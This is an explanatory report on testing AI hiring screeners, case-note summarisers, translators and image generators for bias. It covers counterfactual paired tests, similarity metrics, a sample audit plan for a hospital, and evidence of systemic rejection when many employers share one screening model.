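The group that does worst may not be the one the tester expected. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) examined how 18 models rated applicants for credit, jobs and rental housing. Of eight combinations of gender, race and education, White men without a degree had the lowest average rating in all three settings. Testers can find such cases by trying every combination of the chosen characteristics on the same application.

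Data from real applicants can show the same kind of problem but are harder to interpret. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 applications with names masked. GPT-4.1's lowest impact ratio was 0.87 by gender, 0.72 by race and 0.60 for the two combined. Part of that decline is due to chance, because the lowest ratio tends to fall when applicants are split into more and smaller groups. The applicants also had different qualifications. The researchers work for Eightfold, a vendor whose own product had the best ratios by race and for race and gender combined, but not by gender alone.

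#### Disability and assistive technology

In 2024, Glazko and colleagues found that adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered its ranking by GPT-4. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested how five small models treated answers to the disability question on application forms. The candidates were otherwise identical, and every model most often chose the one who answered "no". Declining to answer also reduced a candidate's chances. One model generated the explanation that the chosen candidate had "built a career without needing accommodations". Forcing the models to pick one of three equal candidates probably exaggerates the effect, but the order was random, so position cannot explain it. These results are another reason to keep applicants' answers to equality questions from the screener.

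Newer models still penalise disabled candidates, though only slightly on average. Wang and colleagues tested 29 models, including GPT-5, on jobs in 177 occupations. Models trained in the usual way to follow human preferences chose disabled candidates 6% less often than equally qualified candidates without a disability. They chose women 13% more often than men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. The size and direction of the disability effect differed between models. Human employers appear to be much worse. In earlier experiments, they gave 41% fewer positive responses to disabled applicants.

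Paired tests miss barriers that stop people before they reach the model, such as a form that does not work with a screen reader. A timed video interview may cut off someone who stammers or types answers into a speech device. The disabled people who try out the form should therefore complete the whole application, including any interview, while a tester records where they get stuck.

#### Dialect, accent and second-language writing

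In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found a similar problem in 19 newer models. The models read 15 short self-introductions, each written in both standard American English and African American English with the same content. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by 30 percentage points on average. When names were the only cue, all 19 favoured Black names, by 3 points. An audit that changed only names would have missed the bias against African American English, which was ten times as large.

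Fifteen texts are a small sample, and few people write a résumé as they speak. The risk is greater for interview transcripts, chat messages and personal statements. It may also increase when a system ranks candidates against each other, according to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026).

Second-language English can cause a similar failure. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) compared human and model decisions about immigrants and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 penalised broken English about six to seven times as heavily as people did. The models also gave more weight to a college degree, but only about two and a half times as much, so being more decisive in general does not fully explain the heavier penalty for broken English.

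To test whether writing style affects an applicant's score, the hospital can rewrite a personal statement in several styles without changing the facts. A difference in score would be legitimate if the job required formal writing. A healthcare assistant needs to communicate with patients but not to write formally, so the hospital should expect the same score for each version. For video interviews, people with different accents can read the same answers aloud, and the tester can check the transcripts for errors before looking at the scores.

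#### Career gaps, foreign qualifications and unusual names

A model's stated opinions do not establish how it will treat candidates. All ten models in *BiasLab* (2026) agreed that candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others, but they might still mark down a résumé with a gap. To test for this, the tester should replace a year of work on a résumé with a year of caring for a relative, and add an earlier year of work so that the total experience stays the same.

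A useful first step is to find out which details reach the model. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) traced the data through one matching system and found that the system ignored continuity of employment and did not extract the names of employers or colleges. An employment gap or an unfamiliar college therefore could not lower a candidate's match score, although it might still influence the recruiter.

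For foreign qualifications, the tester needs to vary the name and the institution separately, or a bias against one could look like a bias against the other. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by combining three names, John Smith, Juan Carlos Rodriguez and Omar Al-Hassan, with four universities, in Cambridge (Massachusetts), Santiago, Bogotá and Guayaquil. The hospital could do the same with care certificates that its managers consider equivalent.

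Unusual names can cause errors before they reach a model. A form may reject someone who has only one name, or a parser may drop an accented letter and create two records for one person. Testers should check that the recruiter sees the full name as well as the correct score.

#### Missing or conflicting records

Systems often treat "unknown" as "no", for example when an applicant's certificate carries a name from before marriage or two documents give different dates for the same job. Missing information can also affect groups unequally. When a résumé showed no work experience, the models in Wang and colleagues' study further penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates.

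The tester can take applications that would otherwise pass and delete one date or make two documents inconsistent. The system should send these applications to a recruiter with a note about the problem, and it should do the same when the model refuses to answer.

### Why the findings conflict

Published tests disagree about who benefits.

| Study | What changed | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
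| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns and wording | Salary | Higher for men |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Name | Score | Higher for women |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Name | Yes or no | 2023 model favours men and White names; most later ones favour women and Black names |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated gender, race and disability | Choice of two | Favours women and Black candidates; disabled candidates lose |
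| Törnberg | Name or dialect | Hireable or not | Black names gain; African American English loses |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rating, decision and ranking | No significant difference |

Some of this disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven older models the same résumés and asked separately whether to hire the candidate and what to pay. The models were about 14% more likely to hire women, but most of them offered women less money. The models and résumés were the same, so the reversal must come from the question. Törnberg's results show that the direction of the bias can also depend on the cue, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* shows that it can depend on the model.

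Another proposed explanation has less support. A study of charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them in side-by-side rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage, but they allowed ties, so forced rankings may still give different results. Context also matters, since Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps after adding a company's details to the prompt.

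An employer therefore cannot assume which group its screener favours. A correction in women's favour, based on Keita and colleagues' salary results, could increase the bias of a screener that already favours women for interviews. The employer has to test the output it uses, check for gaps favouring either group, and run a separate test if the same model also suggests pay.

### A test plan for the hospital's screener

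The plan below is for the healthcare assistant job, where a recruiter reads applications that score 70 or more. The first two rows use an ordinary mix of test applications. In the other rows, a ward manager has judged every application good enough for a recruiter to read. The hospital runs each version three times in separate sessions and uses the middle score, except for the identical copies, which it compares run by run. The numbers are starting points, which the hospital can adjust after the first 50 pairs, when it will know how often outcomes differ.

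| Case | What to change | Expected result | Number | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Nothing | Same side of each cut-off | 200 applications | More than 2% differ |
| Names | Name only, at least ten per group | Same side of each cut-off | 1,000 pairs | More than 2% cross, or most changes favour one group |
| Near the cut-off | Name, on applications scoring 65 to 75 | Same side of 70 | 200 pairs | Most changes favour one group |
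| Combined groups | Gender, ethnicity and disability in all eight combinations | Same side of 70 | 100 applications, eight versions each | One combination passes at less than 90% of the best rate |
| Disability | Add a disability-related award and a request for an interpreter | Score no lower; recruiter sees the request | 200 pairs | Scores fall, or a request disappears |
| Assistive technology | Real users complete the form | Everyone can finish | 10 people | Anyone gets stuck |
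| Language | Rewrite the statement in dialect or second-language English | Same side of 70 | 200 pairs | Most changes favour standard English |
| Career gap | A year of caring replaces a year of work; total experience stays the same | Same side of 70 | 200 pairs | Most changes favour continuous work |
| Foreign training | Equivalent certificate from abroad, with local and foreign names | Same side of 70 | 300 pairs for each type of name | Pass rate is below 90% of the local rate |
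| Unusual names | Single, very long, hyphenated or accented name | Same side of 70; recruiter sees the full name | 50 applications, four versions each | Any name is lost or cut short |
| Conflicting records | Remove a date, or put a former name on the certificate | Recruiter receives it with a note | 50 applications | Any automatic rejection |
| No answer from the model | Simulate a refusal or a blank score | Recruiter reads the application | 20 applications | Any automatic rejection |

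## Edge cases in generated text and images

The hospital can test its screener by checking whether changing the name on an application moves it across a cut-off, but summaries, translations and pictures have no cut-off. Two summaries of the same record may differ in a dozen harmless ways and one harmful one. An organisation that deploys a chatbot, summariser, translator or image generator therefore has to decide what to look for before it can count anything.

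Some care services in the UK and the US already use language models to summarise case notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used a model to produce matching male and female versions of social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. Four models then summarised both versions. In one summary by Google's Gemma, a man went to hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The summary for the woman with the same record mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Her summary contains nothing offensive or false, so a search for offensive language would not find the problem.

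### What to look for

#### Stereotyping

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping as language that presents the members of a group as alike, as different from other people, and as true members of the group because they share some trait, even a flattering one. Pictures can stereotype too. Suppose the hospital asks an image generator for nurses and surgeons for a recruitment leaflet. If every nurse is a woman and every surgeon is a man across 50 pictures, the set shows a stereotype that a single picture of a female nurse could not.

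#### Demeaning language

Besides insults, the obvious form, Corvi and colleagues include language that treats adults like children or reduces people to one admirable quality. For example, a wheelchair user might ask a shop's chatbot about a refund and get a reply that praises their courage before answering. A classifier trained to detect toxic text would probably miss this because the words are kind.

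#### Erasure

Erasure hides differences that matter, for instance by denying that a group exists or that it has particular needs. It is hard to detect because the evidence is often something missing. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, ask testers to specify six things:

- who or what the output erases
- which output they are examining
- what information the output should reflect
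- what a better output would look like
- how the actual output plays the matter down by comparison
- which social or historical pattern makes this harmful

Suppose a patient tells a doctor through a translation app that her husband hit her, and the English version reads "we had a fight". This one output is enough to establish the problem, because the patient said that he hit her, "he hit me" is the better translation, and the vaguer wording continues a long habit of minimising domestic violence. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a news summariser writes that a man died in an "officer-involved shooting" instead of saying that police officers shot and killed him.

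#### Misnaming and misgendering

A summariser might replace an unfamiliar surname with a common one, or use a patient's former name because it appears more often in the record. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues gave models the sentence "Elizabeth's pronouns are he/him/his", and some then called Elizabeth a girl (*Agree to Disagree?*, 2025). A tester can create realistic cases by stating a patient's current name and pronouns once and leaving the old ones in earlier notes.

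#### Worse service

A chatbot can give a group worse service without mentioning that group. For example, it might send a booking link to a patient who asks in fluent English how to change an appointment, but only a phone number to one who asks in second-language English. A tester can check for this by sending the same request in several styles and counting how often the replies to each style contain what the patient needs.

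### Counting stereotyped outputs

Bouchard proposes a simple measure for stereotyping. A classifier gives each output a score from 0 to 1, and the tester counts those that reach 0.5:

stereotype fraction = outputs with a score of 0.5 or more ÷ all outputs

Suppose 10 of 1,000 summaries contain a stereotype. The classifier catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 990, which adds about 30 false alarms. It therefore flags about 38 summaries, most of which are harmless. The measured rate is 3.8%, almost four times the true rate of 1%.

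Someone should therefore read the flagged outputs, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the classifier misses. Comparisons between groups need particular care because, as Bouchard warns, toxicity classifiers raise more false alarms on text that mentions minority groups, so a chatbot may appear more toxic because its users discuss those groups.

### Comparing paired outputs

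When the tester has counterfactual pairs, the two outputs can be compared with each other. Bouchard adapts ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap between texts. If *L* is the number of words in the longest sequence that both outputs share in the same order, allowing gaps, and *a* and *b* are the lengths of the outputs in words, then:

ROUGE-L = 2*L* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. Bouchard gives the example of "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work". Each has seven words and they share five, so the score is 10 ÷ 14, or 0.71, although the sentences differ only in their pronouns. Bouchard therefore advises masking words such as "he" and "her" before comparing the texts, which raises the score to 1.

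Masking can hide a real error, though, such as a summary that calls Mrs Smith "he". The tester should check names and pronouns separately before masking them.

Even after masking, the score can be a poor guide to whether a difference matters. The first pair below is a shortened version of a difference that Rickman found, and the second is invented.

| Output for the man | Output for the woman | ROUGE-L after masking |
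|---|---|---|
| He has a complex medical history | She has a medical history | 0.91 |
| He needs help with washing | She requires assistance to bathe | 0.20 |

The first pair scores much higher, but it has lost a word that could affect how urgent the case seems. The second pair means the same thing in different words.

Cosine similarity handles paraphrases better. A model converts each output into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning. For vectors *u* and *v*, the similarity is:

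cosine similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The cosine similarity of the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.8. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers.

In Bouchard's tests, average similarity was about 0.9 for summaries of dialogues and between 0.51 and 0.57 for open-ended prompts such as "The woman should work as...". Bouchard treats the low figures as evidence that the models respond differently to different groups. That may be partly true, but Bouchard does not report how similar the answers to identical prompts were, so some of the difference may be random variation. As with the résumé tests, the tester should also run identical copies of each prompt for comparison.

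### Finding out what changed

Rickman objects that a similarity score can show that summaries of men's and women's records differ, but not how. Counting words is cruder but more informative. The table shows how often some terms appeared in Gemma's summaries of the paired records.

| Term | Women's summaries | Men's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
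| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The source records used these terms equally often for both sexes. Rickman also found only 18 diagnoses that the models had invented across all the summaries, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing men's.

The difference in physical health terms is only about 5%, but an individual summary can still omit an important fact, such as a woman's chest infection. The tester should therefore read the pairs with the largest differences as well as the totals.

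Gemma's summaries were more negative about men than about women, which could put women at a disadvantage, because in social care a negative detail is often evidence that somebody needs help. A tester who relied on sentiment scores, which measure how positive or negative a text is, could have wrongly concluded that the summaries were biased against men.

One of the three sentiment classifiers that Rickman considered gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records, so Rickman dropped it. The scores from the other two were barely correlated (0.09). Any deployer can check its own classifier for bias by running it on the paired inputs before using it on the outputs.

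Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of Rickman's measures. However, Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia. Llama 3 and Gemma were also both small models from 2024.

Paired records also leave out some of the most important cases. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the pronouns would not produce a comparable situation. A deployer needs to have someone compare summaries of such records with the originals.

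### When outputs should differ

Bouchard suggests that low similarity between responses for men and women is a warning sign in career advice, but a clinical system may need to recommend different screening tests for each sex.

Image generators can fail by ignoring differences between groups of people. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) cites the racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini produced. A museum that uses an image generator should test it with requests about particular times and places, as well as general requests for "a doctor" or "a family". Accuracy matters most in the historical pictures, while the general ones should not always show the same kind of person.

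Researchers reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 new questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between groups. For example, a US shop that bans headwear can stop an employee from wearing a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. A staff chatbot that treats the two alike would give bad advice. The researchers also found that some methods of reducing bias can make this kind of error more common.

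### An atlas of everyday bias

Deployers tend to test the situations that already worry them. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range by starting from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies people's daily activities. The team removed vague and unsuitable entries from the survey's 465 activities, then paired each of 268 of the rest with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 combinations.

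For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote a short scenario that offered two reasonable choices and did not mention the characteristic being tested. The same model then played 20 different people from each group and chose what each would do. The researchers measured the gap between the groups that picked a given choice most and least often.

The researchers kept a scenario if the gap was statistically significant, and otherwise had the model write another, up to a limit. Two researchers also removed scenarios that revealed which characteristic was being tested. This left 506 cases covering all 17 of the survey's main categories. Because the process retried when it found no gap, the atlas shows the range of situations where gaps occur but not how often they occur. When the researchers ran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices mostly followed the same order.

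Some patterns recurred in unrelated situations. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as apps and forms, 40% of the time, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters. Very conservative characters preferred paper to digital options, and non-binary characters preferred privacy. In almost half the cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice, despite their different backgrounds and personalities.

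The researchers then recruited 500 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to judge the same 306 cases. They saw two cases at a time and chose which one should get priority for a bias review. The participants were not a representative sample of the public or of the groups portrayed.

| Decision | Largest difference | Gap | Priority out of 306 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a job interview | 65% of Pacific Islander characters joined other applicants' conversation; no White or Asian characters did | 65 points | 1 |
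| Getting a rash treated | 90% of Asian characters booked through an app; no Native American or Pacific Islander characters did | 90 points | 12 |
| Stranger at the door | 80% of women set off a siren; 15% of men did | 65 points | 29 |
| Household reminders | All liberal characters used a shared digital system; no very conservative characters did | 100 points | 80 |
| Arriving at a fishing tournament | 85% of Native American characters went to the visitors' tent; 20% of Hispanic characters did | 65 points | 278 |

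The largest gaps were generally not the ones people most wanted reviewed. The job interview and the fishing tournament both had a 65-point gap between racial groups, but ranked 1st and 278th in priority. Gap size correlated modestly with priority for political ideology (0.26) and almost not at all for race (0.04) or gender identity (0.06). Participants gave more weight to higher-stakes cases and to cases where every member of a group behaved the same way.

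However, participants' judgements are not a reliable measure of harm. Some dismissed a gap because it matched a stereotype they believed, or objected to one because it did not. When male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female characters did, one participant thought the figures must be wrong because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure". Participants gave gender identity cases the lowest priority overall, perhaps partly because they found the non-binary characters' behaviour believable.

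The characters were also role-plays, not real customers. A personal agent that makes similar assumptions about its user could serve them worse, for example by phoning a clinic when it could have booked online. Alexander and colleagues point out that if an agent habitually chose informal channels, its user would have fewer records for a later complaint or appeal. They did not test whether this happens in products that people use.

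### Testing by the people affected

People who know a problem from experience may notice failures that no measure includes. A common automated test for misgendering checks only the first pronoun in the output. Two members of Subramonian's team, both experts on English pronouns, read 2,400 outputs from six openly available models and found errors that this test missed, including wrong pronouns later in the output and gendered words such as "girl". Models also often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name, which an automated test can count as success. Whether that is considerate or insulting depends on the person, so the deployer has to ask the people affected. Subramonian and colleagues recommend giving those most affected a central role in designing such tests.

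Open-ended probing is a practical way to find edge cases. A hospital could invite trans patients, Deaf patients and patients who speak little English to use its chatbot for tasks of their own choosing and record anything that seems wrong. These patients are better at discovering what to test, but an analyst can better estimate how often each problem occurs by turning the complaint into a set of paired prompts and running them repeatedly.

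Testers may disagree, especially about broad questions. When several participants in the atlas study saw the same pair of cases, they agreed on which deserved priority only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Subramonian's two readers agreed 96% of the time when they classified pronouns in the same outputs. The studies are not directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason to ask testers specific questions, such as "Did the reply use your name correctly?", as well as whether they found the reply offensive. The deployer should also record individual objections, because a majority vote can overrule the only tester whom the output describes.

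Testers may spend hours reading insults about themselves. Deployers should pay them, warn them about the material and let them stop at any time. Deployers should also avoid assuming that one tester speaks for a whole group.

Small panels can also miss faults. If a fault affects a quarter of conversations and ten people each have one conversation, the chance that nobody encounters it is about 6%. If the fault affects 5% of conversations, that chance rises to 60%. So if ten testers find no faults, that is only weak evidence that the chatbot works well.

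### From a skewed summary to a decision

A skewed summary becomes an allocative harm when someone relies on it to decide who gets help. Care managers use records to judge how urgent a case is and how much support a person needs. In one of Rickman's pairs, Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". In the woman's version, it described her as independent and able to maintain her personal care "despite her limitations". A manager who read only these summaries could reasonably visit the man first.

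Rickman did not test whether the difference in wording would change how much care managers recommend. A visit in person might correct the first impression, although Rickman doubts that it would remove the whole effect. A care service could test this by giving half of a group of managers the summary from the man's record and the other half the summary from the woman's, then comparing the hours of care they recommend. It should first change the names and pronouns so that both summaries appear to describe a woman. Otherwise, the managers' own reactions to gender could also affect the result.

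The source material may also be skewed before a model processes it. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, analysed 1.8 million notes by caregivers at a large US hospital. Physicians wrote more about women's emotions and men's bodily diagnoses, and they focused less on the pain of Black and Asian patients than on that of White patients. The patients' conditions may have differed, so the wording alone does not prove bias. But if a doctor never recorded a patient's pain, even a faithful summary will omit it. A paired test will not reveal this omission, because both versions start from the same incomplete note.

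Deployers can reduce the risk by linking each summary to the original record and requiring managers to open that record before they refuse or delay care. Managers may skip this step because it takes up time the summariser was meant to save, so the service should check whether they do it.

### Whether to set a numerical limit

The hospital's audit plan allows no demeaning summaries in the test. Without a fixed limit like this, managers who want to launch can explain away each bad output as an exception. A limit also makes it easier to notice when a new version of the model performs worse, and gives whoever can stop the launch a clear reason to do so.

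The case against a numerical limit is that it may have little to do with harm. Corvi and colleagues distinguish what a system produces from its effects on people, and some of those effects, such as people withdrawing from public debate, cannot be measured from outputs. Under a 2% limit on stereotyped outputs, a clumsy joke would count as much as a dangerous medical assumption. A developer could also meet a limit on misgendering by making the model avoid pronouns, or a limit on stereotypes by making it avoid mentioning certain groups, which would replace one representational harm with another.

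Bouchard sets no threshold and advises deployers to choose one with experts and affected communities. Strict limits are best suited to specific errors that a reader can verify, such as a wrong name, a missing diagnosis or a slur. A classifier's stereotype fraction is too unreliable to be the only basis for a launch decision, but a rise from 2% to 4% after an update is a good reason to read more outputs.

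A limit of zero applies only to the outputs tested. If the hospital finds no demeaning summaries among 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. With 3,000 applications a year, that would mean about 30.

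## When many organisations use the same model

The vendor of the hospital's screener may sell the same product to hundreds of other employers, because few organisations can afford to build their own. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of the largest US companies (the Fortune 100) and eight of the ten largest federal agencies use the same screening service. This is an algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

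When many employers use the same model, an audit result averaged over many jobs and employers may hide discrimination in some of them. The same people may also be rejected wherever they apply, a harm that no single employer sees.

### Averages across jobs

Suppose a vendor's product screens applicants for warehouse and finance jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each kind of job.

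| | Group A passes | Group B passes | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Finance | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.95 |

In finance, group B's impact ratio is 0.70, although the combined ratio is 0.95. A z-test on the finance results gives about 2.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A member of group B who wanted a finance job doesn't benefit from other people being hired at the warehouse. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) uses the same pair of jobs to explain how opposite patterns cancel out.

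Pooling results across jobs can also make a fair product look biased. Say the screener passes 60% of all warehouse applicants and 30% of all finance applicants, whatever their group. If group A sends 150 people to the warehouse and 50 to finance, and group B does the reverse, the overall pass rates are 52.5% for A and 37.5% for B. The ratio is 0.71, even though both groups pass at the same rate within each job.

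Auditors therefore need a separate result for each job, even though this leaves fewer people in each comparison.

### Adverse impact in the pymetrics data

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real applicants. It uses records of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information before publication but could not block their findings.

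Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants.

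The researchers could not see employers' final decisions. They treated "do not recommend" as a rejection because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read. This assumption is reasonable, though some recruiters may have looked further down the list.

Pooled across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same reassuring conclusion from pooled data.

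Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position that had at least 30 applicants of known race. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
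| Group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's summary describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. The shares of applicants are higher.

The affected positions received far more than their share of applications. This may be partly because a gap is easier to confirm when more people apply, so some positions with fewer applicants may have had equally large gaps that the test could not detect.

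Grouping similar jobs still hid adverse impact in individual positions. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but one in six of those positions showed adverse impact. Results by gender alone showed adverse impact against women in only 17 positions and against men in one, yet 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The method accounts for part of that figure, because the highest selection rate among eight groups tends to exceed the highest among four.

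These results are striking because pymetrics had tried to prevent them. The outside audit that Kun describes had confirmed that the company checked its models against the four-fifths rule before delivery. The problem may have arisen because later applicants differed from the people in the company's test data, but the study did not establish the cause. An employer that knew the race of enough applicants could have found the problem by counting recommendations by race for each of its jobs.

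About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them underestimate the harm, since they could not count affected people of unknown race or test positions where too few applicants had stated their race. They probably did undercount the people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low, because applicants who stated their race may have done better or worse than those who did not. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, so a ratio below 0.8 shows a disparity but not always a possible breach of US law.

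### When rejections stop being independent

A person applies to ten employers, each of which rejects 40% of its applicants. If the decisions are independent, the chance of ten rejections is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. If all ten employers use one system that gives the same verdict every time, the chance is 40%. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so none would notice the difference.

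Rejection everywhere a person applies is called systemic rejection. To measure it, an auditor needs to know how often it would happen by chance. If the positions that someone applied to have selection rates *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₖ, then:

expected rate of systemic rejection = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × ... × (1 − *s*ₖ)

For two positions that pass 70% and 50% of applicants, the expected rate of failing both is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. The auditor averages this figure over everyone who made the same number of applications, then compares it with the actual share who failed every time.

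Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, had earlier proposed dividing the observed rate of shared failures by the expected one. A result of 1 means that failures overlap no more than they would by chance. They also tested whether systems that share only some components fail the same people. When simple models for different tasks were trained on data from the same people, their failures generally overlapped more than when they were trained on separate samples, although their accuracy was almost identical. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects, and in the image tests it reduced the overlap. The overlap was also greater when measured for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing groups can miss a person whom every system fails.

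#### Repeated rejection by pymetrics models

In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. This comparison is rough, but when the researchers used each position's actual rejection rate, they still found more systemic rejection than expected at every number of applications.

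Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, failed every time. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers almost 36,000 people. Both results count only positions in the pymetrics data, and the same people may have found work through employers that didn't use pymetrics. About 84% of applicants appear in the data only once.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed Kline, Rose and Walters' correspondence experiment, which used 83,000 fictitious applications. They treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person. Among "people" who made two applications, 58.2% heard from neither employer, compared with the 57.7% expected if employers decided independently. Among those who made fifteen, 1.9% heard from no employer, compared with an expected 1.6%. Overall, the results were consistent with independent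 decisions.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra overlap may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison does not establish this, because Kline and colleagues made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate might be rejected by ten companies even if each had a different recruiter. A better comparison would track real people applying to employers that use different screening vendors or none.

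#### How widely people would have to apply

The researchers had pymetrics run the stored game results of 939 applicants through 495 models to find out whether people could escape rejection by applying more widely. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models, so each was acceptable to some of the vendor's clients.

But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers limited each person to a more plausible set: the models that person had faced, plus any other model that shared at least one applicant with those. These sets averaged 145 models. When they drew models at random from each set, the share of people who failed all of them fell below 0.1% only once they drew 25 models. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

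About one person makes up 0.1% of 939, so the exact figure depends on a few applicants who were especially hard to place. Even a successful application would only have reached a recruiter, who might not have offered an interview.

#### Shared models and shared game results

Some overlap was automatic because 42 of the models served more than one company, and each gave an applicant the same score at all of them. But few people applied to two companies that shared a model, so most repeated rejections came from different models.

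Those models often scored the same game results, because Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any application within 330 days. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of similar models from the effect of identical inputs. Someone who played while ill or on an unfamiliar device could not try again for most of a year, whereas an applicant whose résumé fails can rewrite it before the next application.

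The researchers also did not measure how well the games predicted job performance. Some of the people who failed repeatedly may have been poor candidates for those jobs, but if the games did not predict performance, capable people lost several opportunities because of one irrelevant test. This gap matters less for the findings about race, because adverse impact can justify an investigation before anyone has measured ability.

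### Language models from different companies

The pymetrics models were not language models, and most employers that buy a screener today will not ask applicants to play games. Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so competition between AI companies may not prevent a monoculture.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

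The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and simulated employers that interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently, 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants probably suited the job badly, so not every rejection was necessarily a mistake.

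Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested for discrimination as well as overlap. They gave ten downloadable models from different companies a vacancy and two candidate profiles, and asked which candidate to call for interview. They repeated this for 760 pairs of candidates in 76 occupations, changing the apparent race, gender and age of one candidate in each pair. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If the models' preferences had been independent and evenly balanced, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded.

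Each model had a base version, trained only to predict text, and a finished version, trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for the base versions and 17.3% for the finished ones.

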